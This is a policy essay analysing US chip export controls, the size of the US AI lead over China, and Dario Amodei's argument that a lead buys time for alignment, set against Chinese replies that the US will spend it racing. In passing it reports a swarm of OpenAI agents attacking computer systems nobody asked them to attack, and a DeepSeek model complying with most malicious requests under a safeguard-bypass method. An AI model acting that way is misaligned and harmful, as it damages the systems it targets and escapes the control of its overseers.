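# The Chinese argument that the US spends the time bought by chip controls on racing

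## US chip controls, the AI lead and who speaks for China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Officials in Washington defend the restrictions mainly on grounds of national security. Some Western advocates of AI safety defend them because they think American developers could slow down and make their systems safe if they were well ahead of Chinese ones. A Chinese counterargument is that American developers use the lead to go faster, and that Washington has helped them do so by deregulating AI since January 2025.

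Both sides of that exchange take a lot for granted about chips, how far ahead the United States is in AI, and who speaks for China.

### Compute and alignment

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from data centres that hold thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them.

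More compute has generally meant better models, so developers of frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time) have used more of it. The compute used to train such a model has doubled about every six months and grown 350-million-fold over 13 years, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Good algorithms and data matter too, but a government can stop a chip at the border more easily than an algorithm. Outsiders can also detect the buildings and electricity that big training runs need, and officials can count a chip's operations and set a threshold. But as Ansari points out, export controls alone don't let officials check whether a chip has moved to a third country after its sale, or whether a barred company is renting the same chip over the internet.

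Compute denial means keeping a rival country from getting advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, or from using such chips remotely. It is meant to produce a lead, which is the time, usually measured in months, by which one country's best models are ahead of another's.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is difficult because developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the model can pass every test they think of and still have learned something they did not want. Finding that out takes time, which a lead might provide. A developer is racing if it instead uses the lead to advance capabilities as fast as possible, even at the cost of safety work.

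### The controls from 2022 to December 2026

The chip controls relied on a legal tool that the first Trump administration had used in 2020 to restrict TSMC's sales to the Chinese company Huawei. This "foreign direct product rule" extends American jurisdiction to goods from anywhere in the world if their production involves American inputs or know-how. The Wire China, a magazine that covers the Chinese economy, reconstructed what followed from interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. In August 2022 the Biden administration privately told Nvidia that it would need licences for its flagship AI chips, the A100 and H100. On 7 October it published the full controls, which covered high-performance chips and the machines for making them, and set a presumption that the Commerce Department would refuse licences for China.

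The rule defined restricted chips by their performance, so Nvidia could design around it by modifying its flagships for the Chinese market, where it sold them as the A800 and H800. Commerce banned both in October 2023 and extended the restrictions to the overseas facilities of Chinese companies. The Netherlands and Japan, whose firms make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, had agreed in January 2023 to impose similar controls, though these remained looser than the American ones. In December 2024 Commerce restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips depend on, and extended its controls to more chipmaking equipment from third countries.

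In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the most ambitious of the controls, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted all countries into tiers with different licensing terms and restricted exports of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

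The Trump administration also treated the controls as something to trade. It banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, chips well below the companies' best, and then in August 2025 reversed the ban in exchange for 15 percent of the sales revenue. At the time, The Wire China described export controls as bargaining chips in the trade talks with Beijing. A September 2025 rule would have extended controls to the affiliates of companies on American blacklists, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, suspended it within weeks. BIS's latest order, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

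The larger concession involved the H200, which is far stronger than the H20 but well behind Nvidia's newest chips. Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) lists the conditions: exports to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers, sellers had to check that buyers were not serving the military, and the US government took 25 percent of the price.

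Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then delayed the imports. The first deliveries came only in August, under China's own case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) reported that by November around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without import approval, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them. For this chip, at least, Chinese policy had become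 more restrictive than American policy.

Two days later the US tightened the controls again. Chinese companies that could not import restricted chips had been able to rent them abroad, for example in Malaysia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that supplies a "significant" volume of compute to companies with headquarters in China or in the other places under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping the chips.

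The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. An H200 rates at roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, which is small for frontier training. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies.

The same document adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned companies that file reports. It also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. As of December 2026, the restrictions of 2022 and 2023 still stand, Chinese companies may buy H200s if both governments agree, and renting chips at scale abroad requires a licence. Morrison Foerster sees a long-term trend towards tighter control, "albeit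 in fits and starts". That is a fair description of the four years as a whole, though the H20 and H200 decisions were large interruptions to the trend.

### How large the lead is

There are two leads, one in models and one in compute, and people often run them together.

The most systematic measure of the lead in models comes from Epoch AI, a research group whose Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. Every model at the top of that scale since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.2 model on 1 December 2025, and it scored 144.6. That was slightly below the 146.8 scored by OpenAI's o3, which had gone on sale more than seven months earlier, in April.

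Those data stop at the end of 2025. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, put DeepSeek's next flagship, V4, about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine benchmarks, two of them kept private so that no developer could have trained on the answers. In July CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, had probably been the world's best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release, but that it too lagged behind the leading American models. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap might reach nine months.

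Other reports from the same year suggest that the US had almost no lead. In July Moonshot, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3, and Axios reported in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that it had "all but erased" the American lead. In April Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that only 2.7 percent separated the two countries' top models.

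Much of this disagreement is about how to measure the lead. The Axios story relied on Kimi's place in a ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), and a model can lead at that and trail elsewhere. On the Epoch scale, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored only about 5 percent below OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out ten days later, but V3.2 had not yet matched the best models from April. A small gap in scores can take a long time to close, and the percentage does not show how long.

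Turning scores into months is rough work as well. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, as Epoch AI calculates, and at that pace a gap of 8 points would be worth nearly seven months. Yet when Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models in early 2026, the average lag came out at four months. A lag depends on which models happened to come out when. (Open against closed is also a different comparison from China against the US, though many of the best open models are Chinese.)

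There may be no single figure for the US lead in AI. *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, argued in June that the gap had come to differ by type of use. It said China had roughly caught up in ordinary Chinese conversation and in small models that run on a home computer, but needed another one to two years to catch up on complex coding jobs that run for hours without supervision. The coding gap matters a good deal here because AI would have to do that sort of work to help build its own successors.

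The evidence suggests that four to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the US lead in general capability, so anyone who hopes to use that lead for alignment work has about that long.

The US lead in compute is much wider. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave the figures in testimony to a House committee in April. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI investors, planned to spend a little over $53 billion on AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four biggest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion between them in 2026. Chinese chipmakers are growing quickly and supplied 41 percent of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 percent of that market before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026. But each chip is still well behind Nvidia's best, and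 China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, from the Dutch company ASML. Chinese factories have to print circuits that fine in several passes on older machines, and many of the chips fail.

Chinese developers have stayed within months of US developers with much less compute. Chan credits more efficient models, smuggled chips, compute rented abroad and distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Tighter chip controls can widen the US lead in compute almost at once, but their effect on the lead in models, which would give time for safety, is slower and less certain. Chan also thinks the controls have spurred China to build its own chip industry, so they may slow Chinese AI now but speed it up later.

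### Who speaks for China

Spokesmen for China's foreign and commerce ministries state policy, so their statements are the best evidence of Beijing's public position. They are weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe in private, and no evidence that the factual claims in them are true.

Chinese state media include the Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily group; Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper; and China Daily, which is written for foreigners. Their commentators can be ruder than a spokesman and can try out arguments the government has not committed to. Their articles show which arguments the authorities are content to let circulate. In October, for instance, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". That may well be the correct difference in scores, but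 scores are also the measure that makes China's position look best.

University institutes, company researchers and commercial sites have less authority than a ministry but more freedom. The essay on Huxiu plainly described for Chinese readers where Chinese models lose track of long tasks or go wrong, and it is hard to imagine a ministry spokesperson doing the same. These writers still work under censorship, and some must please their employers, so their silence on a subject means little. But when a Chinese engineer and a Chinese ministry make the same criticism of the US, the engineer usually gives more detail.

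Beijing objects to American chip controls, but it has also held back most of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell. This conduct suggests that Beijing wants independence from American chips more than it wants the chips, which helps in interpreting its complaints about the controls.

American sources are not neutral either. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" while lobbying to sell more chips to China, and CAISI is a US government body that evaluates a rival country's models. Knowing a source's interests helps a reader decide how far to trust an unsupported claim, but it matters much less when anyone can check the argument's premises. Whether American companies have used their lead to race is largely a matter of public record.

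## The argument that a lead buys time for alignment

The clearest statements of the buying-time argument come from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei has long warned that AI could become catastrophically dangerous, and his company is one of those racing to build it. In an interview on 5 February, ChinaTalk podcast host Schneider (2025) asked him how someone worried about racing had come to support export controls.

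Amodei answered that AI is worth so much, economically and militarily, that if the US and China were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. Any American politician who proposed restricting dangerous systems would hear that China would then jump ahead, an objection Amodei called "absolutely correct". But if the US were two years ahead, he argued, it could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe and still be 18 months ahead.

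A country can get ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei expected the US to do some of both, but speeding up uses time that a careful developer needs. Export controls widen the gap without using up that time, which is why they appeal to someone who cares about safety. Amodei told Schneider that this approach "may be futile", but that it was the best way he could see.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years would give democracies a "buffer", which they could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. He had only "a slight moderation" of the pace in mind. He thought it was untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because anyone who carried on would soon build the same thing.

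The argument has five premises:

1. Chip controls slow China's AI development.
2. Slowing China gives the US a lead, or a longer one.
3. A country with a long enough lead can slow down without losing it.
4. The US will in fact slow down.
5. The time gained makes AI safer.

The Chinese reply attacks premise 4. The other four premises vary in strength, and some of their weaknesses affect how much time a lead provides.

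### From chip controls to a lead

Some of the best evidence that the controls hurt comes from Chinese executives. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes two of them. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been. Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that tighter controls would widen the gap with the US in the short term.

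Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese companies partly to limited capital, especially among startups. American companies would presumably have more chips than Chinese ones even without the controls.

Amodei never expected the controls to keep every chip out of China. He told Schneider that they could not have stopped DeepSeek from getting the 50,000 or so chips it reportedly had. But a million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars and be much harder to smuggle. He also accepted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years. That didn't trouble him, because he expected the critical period for AI to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest.

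The case for the controls depends on when the most dangerous AI systems arrive, because the controls slow China now but strengthen its chip industry later. If those systems arrive by 2030, that trade-off works well for the controls' supporters. If they arrive in 2040, the US may have slowed China too early and face a better-equipped rival when they do.

There is less evidence that slowing China lengthens the American lead. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, expected the gap in capabilities to widen if technical trends continued and the controls took effect. Yet after four years of controls, the lead is still only about four to nine months, far short of Amodei's two years.

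Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, says that smuggling, rented chips and distillation had kept Chinese companies close to their US rivals. Anthropic thought the US might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if Washington closed off these routes. The paper cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of processing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study that estimates the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened the controls.

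Anthropic expects an advantage of that size to compound. A developer with more compute can run more experiments, so it finds better algorithms, and it can also use its models to work on their successors. This mechanism is plausible, but it has not yet produced a lead of the size Anthropic wants. Washington restricted the renting of chips abroad only in November, six months after the paper, so nobody can yet say how much that loophole mattered.

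A lead can also disappear overnight if someone steals the models. Amodei admitted to Schneider that keeping the most powerful models from Chinese state hackers for two years would be "quite challenging". He hoped that American counterintelligence and the models themselves would help defend them. So even chip controls that work perfectly are not enough to secure a two-year lead.

### From a lead to safer AI

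Whether a leader can afford to slow down is partly a matter of arithmetic:

remaining lead = present lead − American slowdown + further delay to China

In Amodei's example, the US now leads by 24 months, so a six-month slowdown would leave it 18 months ahead even if China were delayed no further. If the lead were seven months, the same slowdown would leave one month. To finish 18 months ahead in that case, the US would need the controls to delay China by another 17 months. This helps explain why Anthropic wants a longer lead before any slowdown begins.

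This calculation may be a little too pessimistic. If American companies released stronger models later, Chinese developers would have less to distil and would probably slow down somewhat too, though no one knows by how much.

Others without Amodei's commercial interest in premise 3 have reached similar conclusions about it. Hal Brands argued for it in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), though he added that Washington would have to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return. The newsletter writer mtslive went further in *America First*, suggesting that if only one country can produce a frontier model, perhaps it can set the pace by itself.

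But American companies may not use a lead over China to be more cautious. The lead removes one reason to hurry, but they also compete with each other for customers, investors and staff, and would do so even if China had no AI industry.

Amodei answered this by telling Schneider that American companies "can all be brought under the same law", whereas no authority governs both the US and China. If Congress required every American developer to take the same precautions, none would lose ground to the others. The lead would help Congress act, because opponents of regulation could no longer say that China was about to overtake the US. In this form, which I take to be the strongest, the argument depends on American politicians making companies cautious rather than on companies becoming cautious just because they are ahead.

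In his January essay, Amodei complained that US policymakers had largely rejected both chip controls and "judicious regulation", and he blamed the trillions of dollars a year that AI could earn. American developers could earn that money whether China is two months or two years behind. If it is the main reason they hurry, a longer lead will not slow them down much.

Premise 5, that extra time makes AI safer, depends on when the time comes. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers had little to study. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thought that "an extra year or two" of alignment work before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the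 risk. This is reasonable, but by the same reasoning a leader can always justify saving its lead for later, when researchers will be able to learn even more from the models.

Even if American companies use their lead to make their own models safe, that won't make Chinese models safe when they catch up. Anthropic reported in May that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. It also cited a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic used these figures to argue for an American lead, but they are also a reason to doubt that a lead is enough, since a Chinese developer whose safety practices hadn't changed would reach the same capabilities a year or two later. Amodei hoped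 that safety methods would spread in the meantime, and he told Schneider he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's.

### Buffer, leverage and dominance

The lead described so far is a buffer, time to use up on safety work. Supporters of the controls also want the lead as leverage to get Beijing to agree to limits on AI, and as a source of military or economic dominance. These three aims are easy to confuse because they all call for the same chip controls, but they call for different behaviour afterwards. A country that uses its lead as a buffer lets it shrink. A country that wants leverage has to keep its lead until it gets an agreement, and then be willing to trade some of it away. A country that wants dominance should keep extending its lead, which every month of caution slows.

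Amodei has argued for all three, often within weeks of each other. In January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued for dominance in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, where they described the prize as "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world".

The same was true of the main argument of "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", the essay Amodei published later that month after a cheap and capable DeepSeek model had alarmed investors. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* quotes the central passage. If China got millions of chips, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might put its AI to military use more effectively than the US. If it did not, only the US and its allies would have powerful AI for a time, and because AI can help build better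 AI, their temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Amodei added that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the benefits of AI for science and medicine. Even so, using a temporary lead to gain a durable one is close to the opposite of using it to proceed cautiously.

In the ChinaTalk interview about a week later, Amodei made the buffer argument and, towards the end, also argued that a lead would give the US leverage. He said the US could not hope to be more than two years ahead, so it would eventually have to work out some international system for governing AI, and it should negotiate "from a place of strength". He told Schneider that the plan "isn't just like, crush our adversaries".

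Anthropic again emphasized national advantage in its Senate testimony that December. Its witness, Chhabra (2025), called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic may only have chosen the argument most likely to persuade senators. But senators who support controls for national advantage have not agreed to slow AI development.

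In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei devoted a long section to the danger of AI-enabled dictatorship, arguing that democracies with a predominance in AI could "contain" autocracies as well as defend themselves. He spent only a paragraph, near the end, on the argument that a lead buys time for alignment. He acknowledged that taking time to build AI safely was in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian countries.

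The buffer is almost absent from Anthropic's May paper. Anthropic warned that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also said that a long lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI. But most of the benefits it listed were strategic or economic. It said an overwhelming American advantage would be "a powerful deterrent to aggression", American AI would be "the backbone of the global economy", and Washington would gain "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

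Anthropic did not promise in the paper to slow down, or ask the government to make it slow down. It wanted democracies to adopt AI faster. In its favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". If the US were using its lead to work on safety, the lead would normally shrink, or at best hold steady. Readers who knew only this paper could fairly conclude that the purpose of the lead was to win the race.

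In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, and make membership attractive enough to draw in other countries. The proposal combines dominance with leverage. In the same essay, he called for mandatory testing of frontier models and for government power to block dangerous ones, the sort of law premise 4 requires. But he defended these measures on public safety grounds and did not present them as the purpose of the lead.

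Anthropic was still asking for a longer lead in July. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company wanted tighter controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation.

### Pacing and controls together

The September essay urged much more caution. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He concluded that American companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His plan for this began with outside evaluators inside Anthropic.

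Amodei wanted the chip controls tightened at the same time. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. A hostile Global Times report, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), quotes his forecast that these measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

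This is the fullest version of the buying-time argument, because the person asking for the lead also says that his own side should slow down. It also requires far more from the controls than the 2025 version did. If the US is seven months ahead and slows down by a year, the controls would have to delay China by a further 12 months to keep the lead at seven months, and by 17 months to widen it to a year. If the US slowed down by two years, widening the lead to a year would require a delay of 29 months. The controls would quickly have to become much more effective than they have been.

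China could also agree to slow down, and Amodei accepted that pacing AI worldwide would require its cooperation. But Beijing has less reason to accept limits if it believes Washington will use the time to get further ahead, and Amodei had just said he wanted a wider lead. He could reply that Beijing will only negotiate seriously with a country it cannot catch. That may be right, but Washington would then have to make a credible offer to stop short of dominance, and the September proposals for China were mostly restrictions.

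The buffer argument depends on Washington's agreement but not Beijing's. Amodei first told Schneider that American companies could slow down together under a law that applied to all of them. Nearly two years later, in November 2026, he followed up with principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

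## The Chinese reply and what it claims

Beijing answered Amodei's September essay within two days. Chinese officials and newspapers mostly attacked his motives and his plans for China. Few addressed whether the US would slow down once it had its lead, though the buying-time argument depends on the answer.

### Ministries and state media

On 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about the essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He did not comment on how the US uses its lead.

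The commerce ministry was harsher, but reports disagree about what it was responding to, and it may not have been talking about Amodei's plan. Stan wrote that the ministry had called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". An Associated Press story that ABC News ran connected the ministry's remarks with an accusation that three American security agencies had made a few days before the essay. The agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. The ministry called the accusation groundless and said the US was pursuing a monopoly of the AI industry.

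The Global Times replied at more length in a commentary on 13 September. The Beijing Daily (北京日报) reposted the Chinese text as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), which means roughly "Targeting China's AI: America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script". The commentary describes the essay as a two-step plan in which the US would first cut off China's chips to open up a gap, and then negotiate with it, on conditions, about slowing down together. That is a fair account of the lead as leverage, but it leaves out the lead as a buffer. The commentary mentions an American slowdown only as something Amodei feared China would exploit, and doesn't address whether it would happen.

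The commentary's writers said Amodei's real aim was to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in the English version quoted by The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). They also made one claim about safety, that shutting China out would raise the risk of people losing control of AI. They reasoned that China is among the largest and most open suppliers of AI, so splitting the industry would mean more trial and error everywhere. They did not explain why this would make any particular model harder to control.

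The next day the Global Times published interviews with three specialists. Xiang Ligang, a veteran observer of telecoms and technology policy, said Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that pacing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation while asking for restrictions to slow China down. Xiao Qian, vice dean of the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, pointed to the pressure that cheap, open Chinese models put on Anthropic's business. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei and now directs research on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen, said technology companies gain by making AI look more dangerous than it is. He argued that once people believe AI will decide the fate of nations, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and investors value it more highly. He added that the long-term risks should be taken seriously.

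On 16 September, someone in the paper said directly for the first time that the Americans would not slow down. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Ma Jihua, a telecoms industry expert. "No company will actually slow down," Ma said. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Ma offered no evidence from inside any company, but Qi's article gave some evidence about Washington. It reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had said the day before that the US could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

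### Researchers and an engineer

Yao Xu and Guo Borui, two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, had examined Anthropic more closely in June. Their paper, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), responded to Amodei's essay on AI policy of that month, in which he asked for compulsory testing of frontier models. Yao and Guo argued that such tests would cost Anthropic little, since it already runs expensive ones, but would heavily burden startups, universities and open-source developers.

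Two days later, Yao and four colleagues published a Fudan University paper, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Anthropic had asked the world's leading laboratories to slow down or pause together, and had then released two new models within a week. The researchers took this as a sign that leading companies will not slow down voluntarily while competition is intense. They also complained that Anthropic had been vague about its willingness to join a pause. But they acknowledged that its proposal was conditional on other laboratories stopping too, so Anthropic broke no promise by continuing. Their evidence shows how weak a conditional offer is when nobody takes it up, but it is less useful for predicting what Anthropic would do if a law required it to slow down or pause.

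In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), staff reporters at Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, made a commercial argument against the May paper in which Anthropic asked for a lead of 12 to 24 months. They noted that Anthropic's models reportedly cost two to three times as much to use as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's, and suggested that Anthropic cut its prices instead of lobbying. They did not discuss what the US would do with that lead.

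The most personal statement came from Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI models run efficiently on chips. His blog post of 13 September spread widely in China, and *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu expected AI to match his skill within a year, but he kept working on it. He wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," because if he slacked off, other companies would build the same thing and end his career anyway.

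Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone. He wrote that Anthropic controlling it would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves, so an American lead would frighten him even if Anthropic spent every month of it on alignment. DeepSeek did not endorse the post, and as of 18 September it had not asked him to take it down.

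### The use-of-lead reply

None of these people makes the whole argument that American developers waste the lead. A reader has to assemble it from parts. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Supporters of chip controls want them to lengthen the American lead over China.
2. The lead buys time for alignment only if the US uses it to slow down.
3. Washington will not make American companies slow down.
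4. The companies will not slow down of their own accord.
5. So the lead goes on racing, and the controls buy no time for alignment.

The closest thing to a single source for the Chinese reply is an academic article from October 2025, before Amodei's plan existed. Lu and Cai (2025), in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (roughly, "The new stage of the US–China AI contest under Trump 2.0"), connected the chip controls, President Biden's order on AI safety and Trump's AI Action Plan. Lu Chuanying is a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, and Cai Yue is a doctoral student there.

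They wrote that Biden's policy aimed both to stay ahead, partly through export controls, and to build a system for governing AI safety around Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked that order, they wrote, and his administration put competitive advantage above safety and tried to stop the states from passing safety measures, while continuing to restrict China. In their account, the American goal had changed from staying ahead to "locking in the gap" (锁死差距), so that China could never close it.

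Lu and Cai therefore supply the first premise and most of the third. They do not mention buying time for alignment, and they conclude that the two countries should cooperate on crisis hotlines, limits on dangerous uses and common methods of testing. They also weaken their case by reporting that two memoranda from the White House budget office kept some risk-management requirements. They infer from this that the administration's loud rhetoric against regulation did not translate directly into policy.

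Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry's institute, made a shorter version of the same comparison the day after the Action Plan came out. *美发布“AI行动计划”应对中国竞争* (倪 and 吴, 2025), a Global Times report in Chinese, quoted him as saying that Biden had stressed regulation and Trump wanted to loosen it, but that both took the same approach to exports to China. If he is right, the US kept the controls while dropping the safety rules, so the controls don't ensure caution. Zhou didn't draw this conclusion. He went on to complain that the controls broke World Trade Organization rules and disrupted supply chains.

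Ma bluntly asserts that companies will not slow down voluntarily, and the Fudan researchers infer it from one company's conduct. Liu Shengyu's explanation is that each developer expects the others to carry on, so holding back seems like a large sacrifice that achieves nothing. He was describing his own position at DeepSeek, but the reasoning applies equally to an engineer at OpenAI. It also fits Amodei's view that only a law binding all American companies could slow them down together.

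The second premise is that a lead buys time only if the leader slows down. It comes from the Western side, and Amodei's example of a six-month slowdown depends on it. The Chinese speakers never state this premise, which is one reason their remarks often seem to miss the argument that chip controls buy time, even though they are close to a good objection to it.

A supporter of the controls has at least two replies. The first is that the third and fourth premises are forecasts, while the Chinese evidence for them is about 2025 and 2026, and a government that has deregulated can still pass new laws later. The second draws on Lu and Cai's own explanation of Washington's deregulation, which they attributed to the uncertain return on enormous investments, the influence of the "tech right" around David Sacks (then the White House official in charge of AI policy), and pressure from foreign competition.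 They wrote that fast progress by China's cheap open models had shortened the "buffer period" (缓冲期) of the American lead. If a shorter buffer helped to end the safety rules, a longer one might help to bring them back, which is what Amodei told Schneider.

That second reply works only to the extent that Chinese competition caused the American policy. The money and the tech right would remain even if the US were 24 months ahead, and Lu and Cai did not estimate how much each cause mattered. Still, the closest Chinese source for the use-of-lead reply explains American policy in a way that a defender of the controls could accept, which is awkward for that reply.

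Some Chinese developers may not believe the reply either. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, said that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. He said they think American laboratories are dealing with the hard problems of alignment and security, and that they can "piggyback on that work". Companies with that plan must expect the Americans to produce safety methods they can borrow. But this is one American's account of what Chinese companies think, and the companies could be wrong about the Americans.

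Even if the conclusion is true, it defeats only one reason for the controls and does not affect the national security reasons. It does not show that the controls make AI more dangerous, as the Global Times commentary claimed, because American companies might race just as fast without a lead. In that case, they would not be using the lead for either racing or safety. The reply would still succeed, because the buying-time argument requires the time to be used for safety.

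### Three arguments that travel with it

In 2026, Chinese speakers mostly argued instead that American talk of safety is a cover for containing China, that it serves company profits, or that nobody can seek cooperation with China while containing it.

The Global Times commentary is the plainest case of the cover argument. Amodei wrote openly that he wanted to widen the American lead, yet the commentary treats containment as a motive hidden behind the language of safety. It also claims that he does not mean the rest of what he wrote. Zhang gives some reason to doubt that. At a conference in Seoul this summer, she told a Chinese attendee who has worked around AI for years that Amodei prefers democracy, expects AI to bring enormous power, and therefore wants democracies to dominate it. The man was baffled that there was nothing more to Amodei's reasoning. Zhang thinks analysts in Beijing, who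 study balance sheets and polls for signs of a coordinated plan, often miss how sincerely Americans hold such beliefs.

Whether Washington is sincere does not determine how the lead is used. Even if Washington cared only about holding China back, American companies might slow down because another incident like the swarm attack had frightened Congress into passing a law. The controls would then have bought time for alignment by accident.

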